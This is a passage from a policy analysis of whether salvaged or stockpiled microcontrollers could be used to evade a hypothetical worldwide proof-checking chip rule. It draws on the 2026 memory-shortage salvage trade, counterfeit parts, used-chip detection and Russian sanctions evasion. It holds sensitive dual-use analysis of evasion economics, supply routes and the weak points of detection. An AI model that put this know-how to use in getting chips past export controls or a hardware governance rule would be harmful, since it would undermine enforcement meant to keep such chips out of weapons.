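The story is second-hand. Wennink did not name the company or say how many machines it had bought, and he spoke of semiconductors in general, so the company may have wanted power chips instead of microcontrollers. ASML also benefits when people believe that the world needs more chip factories. The story is separate from the later claim that Russia used chips from appliances in its weapons.

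It is still plausible, because a missing chip can be worth far more than its price. The cost of getting one from a device is:

cost per working chip = (*P* − *R* + *L*) ÷ (*n* × *y*)

Here *P* is the price of the device, *R* is what the rest of it sells for, and *L* is the cost of labor and testing. The device contains *n* chips of the type the buyer wants, and a fraction *y* of them still work after removal. In the table, *n* is 1 and *y* is 85 percent. The prices are rough guesses, meant to show how much the source of the chip matters.

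| Source of the chip | *P* − *R* | Labor and testing | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| New washing machine | $370 | $12 | $449 |
| Discarded washing machine | $5 | $12 | $20 |
| Loose circuit board from a scrap dealer | $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.59 |

At $449 per chip, buying new washing machines for their chips makes sense only for a company that would otherwise lose a sale with a profit of more than $449. A factory that earns $1,000 on each $5,000 control unit, but is missing one chip per unit, would still make $551 on each unit it finished with a washing machine chip. A company that makes $30 gadgets would do better to stop production and wait.

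The cost per chip also depends on how many useful chips each machine contains. If the conglomerate could use three chips from every washing machine, the cost would fall to about $150 each, but 10,000 chips would still cost $1.5 million. Buying new appliances for their chips is an emergency measure for companies with valuable products and could never be a cheap way to supply large numbers of small devices.

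Scrap boards are much cheaper because someone else has already paid to collect the device and take it apart. A chip from a scrap board costs 59 cents, about half as much as an average new one. While new chips are freely available, few manufacturers would accept the extra trouble and risk to save 47 cents a chip. If a proof-checking rule raised the price of unchecked chips to $5, salvagers could make more than $4 on each one, enough to make it worth searching boards that they now sell for their copper and gold.

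### Salvage in the memory shortage of 2026

A current case is better documented than the washing machines. Demand from AI data centers has made memory chips, including very old types, scarce and expensive. Popa (2026) reports in *The AI memory crisis just hit DDR2* that contract prices for DDR2, a type of memory that dates from 2003, rose by 55 to 60 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

Manufacturers have begun to reuse old memory in response to the memory shortage. Chinese phone makers are putting chips from phones up to five or six years old into new entry-level models, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Régi memóriákat használnak fel kínai mobilokhoz* (2026), and a special market for used memory has formed, apparently in Huaqiangbei. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage spurs smartphone makers to melt used memory off old devices* predicts that the practice will double by 2027, but TweakPC's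 *Speicherkrise zwingt Smartphone-Hersteller zu gebrauchten RAM-Chips* (2026) says several manufacturers are apparently still considering it.

Google similarly takes apart its own retired servers and has set up an internal supply chain for the parts that still work, according to ServerNews' *Из-за дефицита памяти Google поставит DDR4 из списанных серверов в новые серверы* (2026). Google knows where each server has been and how it was used, and it has thousands that are alike, so it avoids much of the sorting and guesswork that a scrap dealer faces.

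These companies, which are not counterfeiters, began using salvaged chips in ordinary products within months of a steep rise in prices. Salvage can therefore grow quickly when it is profitable enough. However, memory is unusually well suited to salvage. A phone's memory costs many times as much as an average microcontroller, and memory chips from different makers follow common standards, so one can often replace another. Memory also needs no new program, whereas a microcontroller from a discarded phone accessory might be locked, and even an unlocked one would need software written for its exact type.

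The best microcontrollers to salvage would come from large numbers of identical devices that one owner replaces at the same time, such as electricity meters. If a power company retired five million meters of the same model, a salvager could get up to five million matching chips from one seller and would need to adapt a program only once. But if the meter maker had locked the chips, all five million would be useless.

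### How many salvaged chips work

Public evidence on what share of salvaged parts work is poor. The most specific figure comes from Sharpe's trip to Shenzhen in 2008. His interpreter told him that local manufacturers paid 70 percent less for counterfeit parts than for new ones and accepted that up to 15 percent would not work at all. This is hearsay from one person about one market, and it covers all types of parts, not just microcontrollers.

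The ERAI data give a rough check. Of the suspect counterfeits that companies reported in 2025, 24 percent had passed electrical tests, 12 percent had failed, and the rest had no reported result. So two thirds of the parts with a known result worked, at least during the test. Akhoundov thinks the true share is higher, because companies often leave successful tests out of their reports. But the figure also omits some failures, because ERAI does not classify a part as a suspect counterfeit if the only evidence against it is a failed electrical test.

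If 15 percent of salvaged chips are dead, most of them probably failed after leaving the device. At the failure rate in Motorola's records, only about 2.5 percent of microcontrollers would fail in ten years of continuous use. Heat, vibration and rough cleaning during salvage can damage many more. Chips that have been out in the rain are also more likely to crack during soldering. Some chips counted as dead may be working parts with the wrong label.

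For a cheap chip, even a 15 percent failure rate can cancel the saving from buying salvaged parts. With a 70 percent discount, a $1.06 microcontroller would cost 32 cents, a saving of 74 cents. If the builder solders the chips in without testing them, and finding and replacing each dead one costs $5, repairs would average 0.15 × $5 = 75 cents per chip.

The problem gets worse when a device needs several salvaged parts. If each part has an 85 percent chance of working, only 44 percent of devices with five such parts will work the first time. A builder would want to test every chip before using it. For a microcontroller, the test can be just a short program that tries each pin and reports the results, and one machine can test many identical chips in a row.

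### Mixed and mislabeled lots

Chips sold as one type are often a mixture. When an ice detector failed on a Boeing patrol aircraft in 2009, the contractor BAE Systems found that a used part had fallen out of its socket. Dozens of parts from the same lot of about 300 had also been used before, and some differed in size, although they should have been virtually identical.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, had similar trouble when it set up a fake company to buy military-grade parts online. *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) reports that none of the 16 parts GAO received was legitimate. Vendors even filled orders for part numbers that did not exist. Some parts advertised as coming from one production date had different versions of the silicon inside.

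GAO asked for rare parts, parts with impossible production dates and parts that nobody had ever made, and then chose from the cheapest offers, so its result does not mean that every used chip on sale is mislabeled. But it shows that relabeling would be a problem for people avoiding a rule as well as for the US Navy. Drone software written for one microcontroller will not run on a different type with the same part number printed on it.

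Many modern microcontrollers contain an identification code that a computer can read through the programming connector, so a careful buyer could catch most wrong types. Salvagers could also reduce the cost of sorting, one of the main costs of working with mixed waste, by using computer vision to read part numbers on scrap boards and pick out the few types they want. Das lists computer vision for automated inspection among the themes of a symposium on counterfeit parts in 2024 and 2025.

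### Chips that work but may not last

Chipmakers object most strongly to salvaged chips that pass testing. Xilinx, whose chips were in the faulty ice detectors, told the committee that such chips might work at first but that it could be almost impossible to predict how much longer they would last. Toohey compared using them to Russian roulette, because a chip damaged by heat or acid may not fail until the equipment is under stress.

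This is a good reason to keep used chips out of aircraft and medical devices. Replacing suspect memory chips in one American missile system's computers cost nearly $2.7 million. But someone building cheap devices illegally may need the chips to work for only a few hours.

Suppose salvage makes microcontrollers fail 100 times as often as the ones in Motorola's records, which would be 29,300 FIT. Of the chips that pass a test, the share that fails later would be:

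| Time in use | Share that fails |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.003% |
| 100 hours | 0.3% |
| 1 year, running nonstop | 23% |
| 5 years, running nonstop | 72% |

The hundredfold increase in failure rate is an assumption, and damaged chips might fail mostly in the first few hours instead of at a steady rate. If so, a builder could weed out many of the bad chips by running them all for a day before use. At the assumed rate, salvaged chips would be unacceptable in a water pump that has to run for years but almost as good as new ones in a drone that makes a single flight.

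### Telling used chips from new ones

Buyers have good reasons to want a test that identifies used chips, and an enforcer of a proof-checking rule might want one too. Inspecting the outside of a chip is common, but sellers adapt. Sharpe told the committee that his company had detected three new ways of disguising chips since 2009, each designed to pass the inspections of the time. Electrical tests are not enough either, because a used chip in good condition passes them.

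Seagate's hard drives record their hours of operation in a log that users cannot reset. According to CyberInsider's *Seagate uncovers global scheme that sold 1 million used drives as new*, this log helped expose dealers who sold used drives from cryptocurrency operations as new. Seagate estimates that up to a million of these drives may have entered the market, though nobody knows how many the dealers sold as new. Ordinary microcontrollers have no such log. A used one may still contain its old program, but erasing the memory removes it.

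Wear in a chip's working memory is harder to remove, and it shows in the pattern of 0s and 1s at startup. Holding a value weakens the half of the memory cell that keeps it there, so a cell that has held a 0 for years becomes more likely to start as a 1, and vice versa. If a device keeps the same data in memory for most of its life, its startup pattern slowly drifts toward the reverse of that data.

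A large block of memory makes a small drift visible. Suppose a block of 4,096 cells, the whole working memory of an MSP430G2553, held mostly zeros. In a new chip with no built-in preference, about half the cells would start as 1, and chance alone would change that share by a standard deviation of:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 4,096) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

If use had raised the share from 50 to 54 percent, the difference would be five standard deviations, which almost never happens by chance. But manufacturing can also bias a whole batch toward one value, and temperature affects the pattern, so a tester would need new chips of the same type for comparison.

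In *Silicon Dating*, most of the change in the memory cells came early in the simulated use, which makes it easier to tell a used chip from a new one but harder to tell five years of use from ten. Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues reported an average error of 24 percent, but their boards came from a single facility and they knew a good deal about how people had used them. A chip from an appliance with an unknown history would be harder to judge.

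When used chips are rare, even a fairly accurate test for them can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a test misses 5 percent of used chips and wrongly flags 5 percent of new ones. In a shipment of 10,000 chips with 100 used ones, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

Testing whole batches works much better, because a salvager's lot usually consists almost entirely of used chips. In a sample of 20 chips from a lot, the test will flag about 19 as used if they are all used and about one if they are all new. If the errors are independent, the chance of flagging 10 or more of 20 new chips is about one in 90 million.

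For a proof-checking rule, the method has a more basic limit, which is that it detects whether a chip has been used but can't show how old it is. If the rule banned the production of unchecked chips but allowed people to keep using old ones, an illegal factory could claim that its chips came from an old warehouse. Their memory cells would look just like those of real warehouse chips, because neither had ever been switched on.

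## What sanctions on Russia show about controlling commodity chips

A government that cannot tell forbidden chips from permitted ones by testing them can still try to control who buys them. The United States and its allies have tried this with Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Their effort is the best-documented attempt to keep ordinary chips from a large buyer, because investigators in Ukraine take apart Russian missiles and drones and read the markings on the parts.

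Ordinary foreign chips still reach Russian weapons, some within months of leaving the factory. But investigators have found no direct evidence that Russia takes chips from household appliances, so new chips were apparently easier to get than salvaged ones. Under a worldwide proof-checking rule, salvaged chips could become the easier option, because only new chips would contain the check.

### How export law treats ordinary chips

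Export controls normally cover unusual products. The US Commerce Control List describes sensitive goods by their technical properties. Other goods under the same regulations are classed as EAR99, and exporters can send them to most buyers without a license.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. The strict entry for chips in BIS's *Commerce Control List* (2012) covered parts rated for temperatures above 125°C or below −55°C, but exempted chips for civilian cars and trains. It also covered microcontrollers that ran faster than 40 megahertz and contained a compound semiconductor, such as gallium arsenide. The STM32F405 runs at 168 megahertz but is a silicon chip, so this rule would not have covered it. The think tank CEPA describes the low- and mid-range processors in Russian weapons as generic parts that fall outside narrow control lists.

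The rules for Russia are much broader. eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*, the US government's online version of the rules as of July 2026, requires a license to send Russia anything on the Commerce Control List or any product whose customs code appears in a long supplement. That supplement includes the customs chapter for electrical machinery and equipment, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Expands Export Control Restrictions on Russia Belarus and Iran*, so even EAR99 chips need a license. BIS added another 522 codes in June 2024. Officials normally refuse applications, with exceptions for purposes such as medicine and flight safety.

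The rules also cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Conflict Armament Research and Hayes, 2025) counts 39 countries in the coalition that controls exports to Russia. Under these rules, Russia cannot freely buy even a one-dollar microcontroller from any of them. But the restriction depends on where the chip is going. A distributor can still sell the same chip to a toy factory elsewhere in Asia, and nothing in the chip stops a later owner from sending it to Russia.

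### What the Common High Priority List added

BIS, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom also drew up a list of goods that Russia especially wants for its weapons. The list had 45 customs codes in September 2023, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2023), and 50 in BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024). The top tier includes code 8542.31, "processors and controllers", which covers microcontrollers. BIS puts goods in this tier because they are critical to precision-guided weapons, Russia does not make them, and few companies elsewhere do.

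Hayes, an export-control consultant, explains that existing rules already covered the listed goods and that the list, which bans nothing itself, is meant to make sellers check their customers more carefully. British authorities now ask exporters to show that they have made these checks and threaten to prosecute those who have not.

Checks of this kind suit expensive goods better than microcontrollers. Suppose investigating a new customer takes an employee an hour and costs $60. That is 0.06% of the price of a $100,000 order of machine tools, but more than a quarter of the price of 200 microcontrollers at $1.06 each. The code 8542.31 is also too broad to distinguish chips that suit drones from chips that suit toasters, and often the same chip suits both.

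The list identifies the right goods. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organization that documents weapons in war zones, compared it with parts from three types of weapon: a Russian missile, a North Korean missile and the Shahed drones that Iran designed and Russia now also makes. Fewer than 10 percent of the parts were not on the list. But many of the simpler goods on it come from countries that do not apply it, and Hayes regards this as the list's greatest limitation.

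### The claim about dishwashers and refrigerators

On 11 May 2022, less than three months into the war, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told senators that Ukrainians were finding Russian military equipment full of semiconductors from dishwashers and refrigerators. She presented this as a sign that export controls were working, and said that American technology exports to Russia had fallen by nearly 70 percent and that two tank factories had shut (Taylor 2022, *Russian troops are resorting to dishwasher and refrigerator parts*).

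CAR, whose investigators have inspected hundreds of weapons in Ukraine, wrote in 2025 that nobody had found evidence directly supporting Raimondo's salvage claim. She was passing on "reports from Ukrainians" and defending her own department's policy. If she was right, Russia's army would be the first known to supply itself by salvage.

The reports may have started from the correct observation that weapons and appliances use many of the same chips. A technician who recognizes a part used in washing machines might conclude that it came out of one. *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls* (Feldstein and Brauer, 2024) describes a Russian reconnaissance drone, the Orlan-10, with a Texas Instruments chip that is common in heating and air-conditioning systems. The drone's flight controller has chips from a product family also used in weather stations and washing machines. Both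 kinds of chip are sold openly, so neither has to come from an appliance.

The claim has nevertheless lasted. Feldstein and Brauer quote Raimondo without questioning it, and in 2026 CEPA wrote that Russian engineers were "reportedly" harvesting microcontrollers from imported appliances. CEPA points to a jump in European exports of appliances and electronics to Central Asia, many of which go on to Russia. These exports could be a source of chips, but Russians also buy appliances for household use, and had to get them through indirect routes after many Western brands left the country.

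Better evidence would be a batch of chips with solder marks from earlier use, or a part number that only one appliance maker ever bought. CAR has sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests asking where particular parts went, and the trails it describes lead to distributors. These trails do not rule out salvage, because a chip in a dishwasher may also have passed through a distributor, and makers seldom give cheap chips individual serial numbers. Some Russian workshop has probably used an appliance chip in a repair, but there is almost no evidence that Russia equips thousands of missiles and drones with them.

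### What investigators found in the wreckage

CAR's teams photograph weapons where they land and record the markings on each part. Since February 2022 they have documented well over 12,000 components in weapons from Russia, Iran and North Korea. For a sample of 3,211 parts from Russian weapons, CAR worked out where the manufacturers were based:

| Weapons | Foreign | Russian | Unknown | Foreign share of identified parts |
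|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 52.5% | 36.2% | 11.2% | 59% |
| Drones | 67.7% | 7.4% | 24.9% | 90% |

The last column leaves out the unknown parts to make the two kinds of weapon easier to compare. The contrast is even sharper in a separate set of nearly 2,000 parts from 20 Shahed-type drones. Investigators identified the brand of more than 1,400 of these parts, and all but 15 of those identified were foreign.

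"Foreign" here refers to the brand on the part. An American-branded chip may come from a factory in Taiwan or Malaysia, and some are counterfeit. The teams see only part of the wreckage, often in poor condition, so the percentages describe what they could examine, not all Russian weapons. Most importantly for an estimate of microcontrollers, the sample includes antennas, amplifiers and voltage regulators. A proof-checking rule would not affect a voltage regulator, because it runs no program.

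North Korea depends on foreign chips even more heavily. The United Nations has had sanctions on the country since 2006, yet CAR identified more than 290 components in the remains of a North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024, and all of them were foreign.

In *One European Chip Keeps Turning Up in Russian Drones*, Tang (2026) counted 270 entries for STMicroelectronics parts in a Ukrainian military database as of May 2026. More than half were for the STM32 family of microcontrollers, which includes the STM32F405. The chips usually sit in the flight controller, where they process navigation data and manage the engine. Russian designers keep using them partly because switching to a different chip would mean rewriting software and redesigning boards.

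The database, which Ukraine's military intelligence publishes, listed 5,534 foreign components from 190 weapons on 2 March 2026 (DroneXL, 2026). By August it listed 5,816 from 202 weapons (LB.ua, *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons*, 2026). That is about 29 per weapon, whereas CAR could identify about 70 foreign parts in an average Shahed. The database therefore probably lists each type of part once per weapon, and its total rises mostly because Ukraine has examined more weapons.

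Another official figure looks too low. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's commissioner for sanctions policy, said in July 2026 that the weapons Russia had fired at Kyiv and its region in six months contained 35,000 foreign components, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026). He counted 5,700 drones and 662 missiles, or fewer than six components per weapon. If each drone had 70, as in CAR's sample, the drones alone would have contained about 400,000. Some of the drones were probably decoys with few electronics, but that could hardly explain the whole difference. The 35,000 may be only the parts that Ukraine has recorded.

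### How old the chips were

Many chips carry a code for the week or month they were made. The code shows how quickly parts get from factories to weapons, and whether Russia could be using up chips it bought before the war.

The fastest case in CAR's study involved a small power converter that a company in China made between 9 and 15 January 2023. Investigators found it on 22 April in the wreckage of a Shahed drone. In just over three months, someone bought the part, sent it to the drone's factory and soldered it in, and Russia received and fired the drone. But the drone came from Iran and the part was not a microcontroller, so the case is evidence about how fast a sanctioned country can buy parts in general.

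In a more recent Russian example, Ukraine shot down two drones of a new type, the Geran-5, in January 2026 and examined the electronics of one. The Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone* (2026) reports dates for two of that drone's parts, both clock oscillators from the American company CTS. One was from February 2024 and the other from September 2025, so neither could have come from a pre-war stockpile. Two parts are a small sample, but Vlasiuk said in July 2026 that parts made in 2025 were still reaching Russia from the United States, Germany, Japan, Taiwan, Switzerland and China.

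A recent manufacturing date makes salvage very unlikely, because appliance makers need time to build, ship and sell their products. Someone could still, in theory, remove a four-month-old chip from a new refrigerator. It is much harder to infer a chip's source from an old date, since a chip made in 2019 could have come from a scrapped machine, a dealer's shelf or a weapons factory's storeroom.

Vlasiuk also thinks that about 30 percent of the Western-branded chips in Russian weapons are counterfeits or extra units that Asian factories made without permission. He did not explain how he got this number. The American investigations of military suppliers showed that traders often make counterfeits from used chips, so some of that 30 percent could be salvaged chips. Russia would then be using salvaged chips, perhaps unknowingly, without having to remove them from old devices itself.

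### One missile with new Russian parts and old foreign ones

A cruise missile that fell near Kyiv in August 2024 gives the most detailed set of dates. It was a Kh-69, and marks on its body indicated that Russia had built it between April and June of that year. CAR's investigators documented almost 800 intact components and published the origin and production year of 466. The Russian share rose steeply after the invasion:

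| Date on the part | Share made in Russia |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 29% |
| 2023 | 90% |
| 2024 | 94% |

Slightly more than half of the missile's 466 parts were still foreign. The shares above each cover only parts of a given age, so they don't show a rapid switch to Russian chips. CAR reports that Russian parts from 2023 made up 45 percent of the total, or about 210. If these were 90 percent of all the parts from 2023, only about 23 foreign parts were from that year, and only one or two can have been from 2024. The remaining foreign parts, more than 200 of them, were from 2022 or earlier, so about nine in ten of the missile's foreign parts were over a year old when Russia assembled it.

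So the parts in this missile were probably old stock, though some could have been salvaged, since their dates fit either explanation equally well. Tang writes that Russia went to war without a chip stockpile. If so, the parts may have come from dealers abroad or from the missile maker's ordinary supplies. A single missile cannot represent all Russian production, and the Geran-5 shows that drone makers were getting newer foreign parts.

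The Russian parts also seem to be mostly simple ones. Of the 39 power transistors that CAR examined in two of the missile's units, 30 were Russian, compared with only 20 of the missile's 71 voltage converters. B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin* (2026) describes an analysis of another missile by the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO, which concluded that Russia had replaced simpler parts but still depended on foreign ones for precise signal processing. According to BlackSeaNews' *В російських балістичних і крилатих ракетах досі дуже багато американських компонентів*, Vlasiuk said in October 2026 that Russia still puts American chips in its missiles because it has not managed to replace them.

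### How controlled chips reached Russia

Most of the chips appear to have first been sold legally. A maker sells to a distributor, which sells to smaller distributors or device makers, and eventually a trader in a country that has not sanctioned Russia sells to a Russian buyer. CAR traced hundreds of supply chains for parts from many manufacturers and found that they often ran through the same few large distributors. Most of the traders further along had no direct link to the Russian, Iranian or North Korean governments and were in it for the money.

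Since 2022 much of this trade has moved to China and Hong Kong. Tang reports that US intelligence officials estimated that about 90 percent of Russia's imported microelectronics came from China by 2023. Russian imports of transistors and microprocessors fell steeply in 2022 but had returned to pre-war levels by early 2024, according to Feldstein and Brauer. The Kyiv Independent describes somewhat higher prices as the main lasting effect of sanctions on the Russian arms industry.

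Vlasiuk says in BlackSeaNews' *«Вони щось не те роблять»* (October 2026) that sanctions and export limits bring results, but not enough of them. He said parts from one Dutch company disappeared from Shahed drones after Ukraine worked with police and manufacturers abroad. A maker that tracks its products closely can apparently stop them from reaching Russia, at least for a time, but Russia can often find a similar part from another company.

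Russia's needs are also tiny compared with the market. Vlasiuk's rough estimate is that it received 2.2 million imported electronic components in 2025. This is plausible if he meant parts for weapons, because Russia was building nearly 3,000 Geran drones a month:

3,000 × 12 × 70 ≈ 2.5 million components a year

Most of these are not microcontrollers, but even if all 2.2 million were, they would be one ten-thousandth of the roughly 22 billion microcontrollers that makers ship each year, or less than an hour's production. Enforcement that stopped 99 percent of diversion attempts could still fail if Russian buyers tried often enough.

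### Why old chips would matter more under a proof-checking rule

The cost of sorting and testing used chips would have cancelled much of the saving for a Russian drone maker. Salvage was not worthwhile as long as traders could supply new STM32s at a somewhat higher price.

Diverting new chips would not get around a worldwide proof-checking rule, because those chips would still run only programs with a valid proof. Someone who wanted to avoid the check would have to find chips made before the rule, make new ones illegally or defeat the checker.

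People avoiding the rules would probably use unused old chips first. The Russian case suggests that these chips would be hard to control, since makers and distributors hold roughly 12 billion of them in the same distribution system through which chips reached Russia despite sanctions. If a government let distributors sell their remaining unchecked chips after the rule began, it would have to monitor all the small orders of the kind that exporters now find too cheap to investigate.

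Russia uses the STM32 widely because its software and boards depend on it, and STMicroelectronics makes hundreds of millions of these chips a year. Many are in household and industrial devices, and Russian buyers have so far left those alone mainly because new ones cost so little. Once new STM32s were unusable, a salvager who found a few thousand identical boards containing older ones would have a product that drone makers already knew how to use.

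### Where the comparison fails

A proof-checking rule would be easier to enforce than sanctions in one respect, because it would change the chips that everyone buys instead of keeping chips from one buyer. An inspector who finds a crate of STM32s today has to establish where they are going, and the papers may be false. Under the rule, an inspector could load a program without a proof and see whether the chip ran it. If it did, and if the law also restricted trade in old chips, the inspector would not need to know who the final customer was. If trade in old chips stayed legal, the inspector would still have to check papers to establish the chips' age.

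The argument that old chips would become more valuable also assumes that the rule on new production works worldwide. China does not take part in the controls on Russia, and most of the diverted chips now come from there. If China or any other large producer kept making unchecked chips, traders could divert those, and builders would have little more need for salvaged chips than Russia has today.

A government could also make its own unchecked chips. Feldstein and Brauer put Russia's most advanced chip factories at 65 nanometers, about 15 years behind American ones. The STM32F103 is an older, 130-nanometer design, so feature size should not stop Russia from making a similar chip. But experts interviewed by Tang say that Russia cannot make such chips at the quality and scale it needs. Russia may have had little reason to try harder while imports were cheap. If a worldwide rule removed those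 imports, a state at war would have a strong reason to expand its own production, and the parts in the Kh-69 suggest that it could do so at least for simpler components.

Unlike a state, a small group cannot build a chip factory or count on friendly customs officials, but it might need only a few hundred chips, which it could take from discarded devices over several weekends. The wreckage in Ukraine comes from states that needed tens of thousands of matching weapons, so it is weak evidence of what a group that needs so few chips would do.

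## Calculating how long the stock would last

Suppose that from a certain date every new microcontroller in the world contains a proof checker. The remaining stock of chips without one could supply a small group almost indefinitely, or the whole electronics industry for a few weeks. There seems to be no published estimate of how long this stock would last. The durations below are new calculations, and most of their inputs are assumptions.

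### Deriving the formula

Let *S* be the usable stock on the day the rule starts, *D* the yearly draw and *d* the yearly loss rate. When *x* chips are left, losses remove *dx* a year and builders remove *D*:

yearly fall = *dx* + *D* = *d*(*x* + *D*/*d*)

*D*/*d* is a fixed number, so *x* + *D*/*d* falls exactly as fast as *x* does. The right-hand side shows that it always falls by the same fraction, *d*, of its current size. A quantity that behaves like this declines exponentially, so after *t* years:

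*x* + *D*/*d* = (*S* + *D*/*d*) × e^(−*dt*)

The stock runs out at time *T*, when *x* is zero. Setting *x* to zero and dividing both sides by *D*/*d* gives:

1 = (1 + *dS*/*D*) × e^(−*dT*)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the duration:

*T* = (1/*d*) ln(1 + *dS*/*D*)

Chips in a clean warehouse have a loss rate close to zero. When *z* is small, ln(1 + *z*) is almost equal to *z*, so the formula becomes *T* = *S*/*D*, the stock divided by the yearly draw.

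If a stock of 220 billion chips shrinks each year by 10 percent and then by another 22 billion, it falls to 176 billion after the first year, then to 136, 101, 69, 40 and 14 billion, and runs out during the seventh. The formula gives a similar answer of 6.9 years.

*Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) derives the same equation for a mineral resource that does not decay but whose use grows by a fixed percentage each year. The two problems match because, at a loss rate of 10 percent a year, having one working chip in ten years requires 2.7 chips now. Later needs therefore use up more of today's stock, just as they would if demand were growing.

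The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) applied the equation to chromium. Known reserves would have lasted 420 years at a constant rate of use, but only 95 years if use grew by 2.6 percent a year. At that growth rate, five times as much chromium would have lasted only 154 years. Similarly, once the stock of old chips is large compared with the rate of use, adding more chips adds little time.

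### Four cases

All four cases start from the earlier estimate of 220 billion chips in devices. That estimate assumes a mean life of ten years, so about a tenth of the chips are discarded each year, which gives the loss rate of 10 percent. This rate includes all discarded chips, even the ones that salvagers save.

Three of the cases assume that builders can use 1 percent of the stock, or 2.2 billion chips. The earlier estimate for electronic waste, about 290 million working chips salvaged a year, provides a rough check. If that number fell by 10 percent a year after the rule began, salvagers would recover 290 million ÷ 0.1 = 2.9 billion chips in all, or 1.3 percent of the stock. This supports the assumption only weakly, because the salvage yields are guesses too.

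| Usable stock | Draw per year | Duration at 10% loss a year | Duration in storage without loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 billion | 22 billion | 6.9 years | 10 years |
| 2.2 billion | 22 billion | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2.2 billion | 100 million | 12 years | 22 years |
| 2.2 billion | 1 million | 54 years | 2,200 years |

In the first case, old chips meet the world's entire normal demand. The whole stock would last seven years, but this is only a theoretical maximum because builders would have to take the chips out of every car, boiler and hospital machine. One percent of the stock would last about five weeks, too short a time for losses to matter. The electronics industry as a whole therefore could not avoid a rule by using old chips.

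People building a limited number of devices outside the rule could do so for much longer. At 100 million chips a year, they would use about 1.2 billion over 12 years, while the other billion went to landfill or shredders. At one million a year, they would use only 54 million chips in 54 years, and more than 97 percent of the usable stock would go to waste. Because of this waste, cutting use to a hundredth makes the supply last less than five times as long.

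The last column assumes that the same 2.2 billion chips are already on shelves. At 100 million a year they would last 22 years, about the age of the oldest chips in Texas Instruments' storage tests. Corroded pins or other ageing would end the supply before the 2,200 years shown in the table had passed. Nobody knows when, because studies of stored chips go back only about two decades.

### How many chips real devices would need

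Current production of drones and robots helps show how large these draws are. President Volodymyr Zelensky says Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* reports an estimate of 8 to 9 million for this year's output of FPV drones, which pilots steer by live video. That fits Zelensky's total, since Ukraine also makes other kinds of drone.

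Chinese exports are the best guide for civilian drones. CFi.CN's *中国无人机出口高增17.8% 贸易顺差持续扩大* (2026) reports that China exported 3.3 million drones in the first eight months of 2026. That is about 5 million a year. Chinese companies have over 80 percent of the world market for civilian and commercial drones, according to yam News' *大陸無人機稱霸全球市場 上半年出口逾240萬架、年增25%* (2026). However, exports leave out the drones they sell in China.

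The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) forecasts that factories will install 655,000 industrial robots in 2026. In 2025, makers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses, according to the federation's *Press Releases* (2026).

The number of microcontrollers in each device is an assumption. The table uses six for a drone: one for flight control, one for the radio and one for each of four motors. It uses 20 for a robot, which has a motor and sensors at every joint. The durations are for 2.2 billion usable chips at a loss rate of 10 percent.

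| Devices | Made per year | Chips in each (assumed) | Draw per year | Duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones | 10 million | 6 | 60 million | 15 |
| Chinese drone exports | 5 million | 6 | 30 million | 21 |
| Industrial robots | 655,000 | 20 | 13 million | 29 |
| Professional service robots | 250,000 | 20 | 5 million | 38 |
| All of these | | | 108 million | 11 |

A draw of 100 million chips a year is therefore enormous for an illegal trade. It would mean making nearly as many drones and robots outside the rule as all four groups together. One million chips would be enough for about 167,000 small drones. DJI, the largest Chinese drone maker, shipped over 200,000 agricultural drones between the start of 2025 and mid-November, according to Xinhua's *DJI Agriculture reports strong 2025 performance* (2025). For a group that needs a few hundred chips, the stock would effectively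 never run out.

Builders might also need fewer old chips than assumed in the table. A program that only turns a motor at the commanded speed could probably pass a proof check, because another chip controls where the drone flies. If so, builders could use new, legal chips for the motors and the radio, and an old one only for flight control. Ukraine's drones would then need 10 million old chips a year instead of 60 million, and the 2.2 billion would last 31 years instead of 15.

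The draw is also unlikely to stay constant. Deliveries through Ukraine's defense procurement agency rose to almost 3.7 times the previous year's level, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. Chinese drone exports rose by 19 percent and shipments of professional service robots by 24 percent. If the draw grows at a steady rate *g*, the growth rate simply adds to the loss rate:

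*T* = [1/(*d* + *g*)] × ln[1 + (*d* + *g*)*S*/*D*]

If the draw started at 100 million chips a year and grew by 20 percent annually, it would use up the 2.2 billion chips in 6.8 years, compared with 12 years for a fixed draw. Starting at a million a year, it would take 22 years instead of 54. The draw is unlikely to stay fixed for half a century, though an illegal trade might not grow as fast as a wartime industry.

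### Which number matters most

The next table varies one number at a time over a tenfold range and keeps the others at their values in the third and fourth cases. The draw ranges from about a third to three times its original value.

| What varies | Range | Duration at about 100 million a year | Duration at about 1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable share | 0.3% to 3% | 5 to 20 years | 42 to 65 years |
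| Draw | 3 times to 0.3 times | 5.5 to 21 years | 43 to 66 years |
| Loss rate | 30% to 3% | 7 to 17 years | 22 to 140 years |

The usable share and the draw have nearly the same effect because the formula depends only on their ratio. Doubling the number of chips people can get has the same effect as halving the number they need. The small differences in the table come from rounding the ranges.

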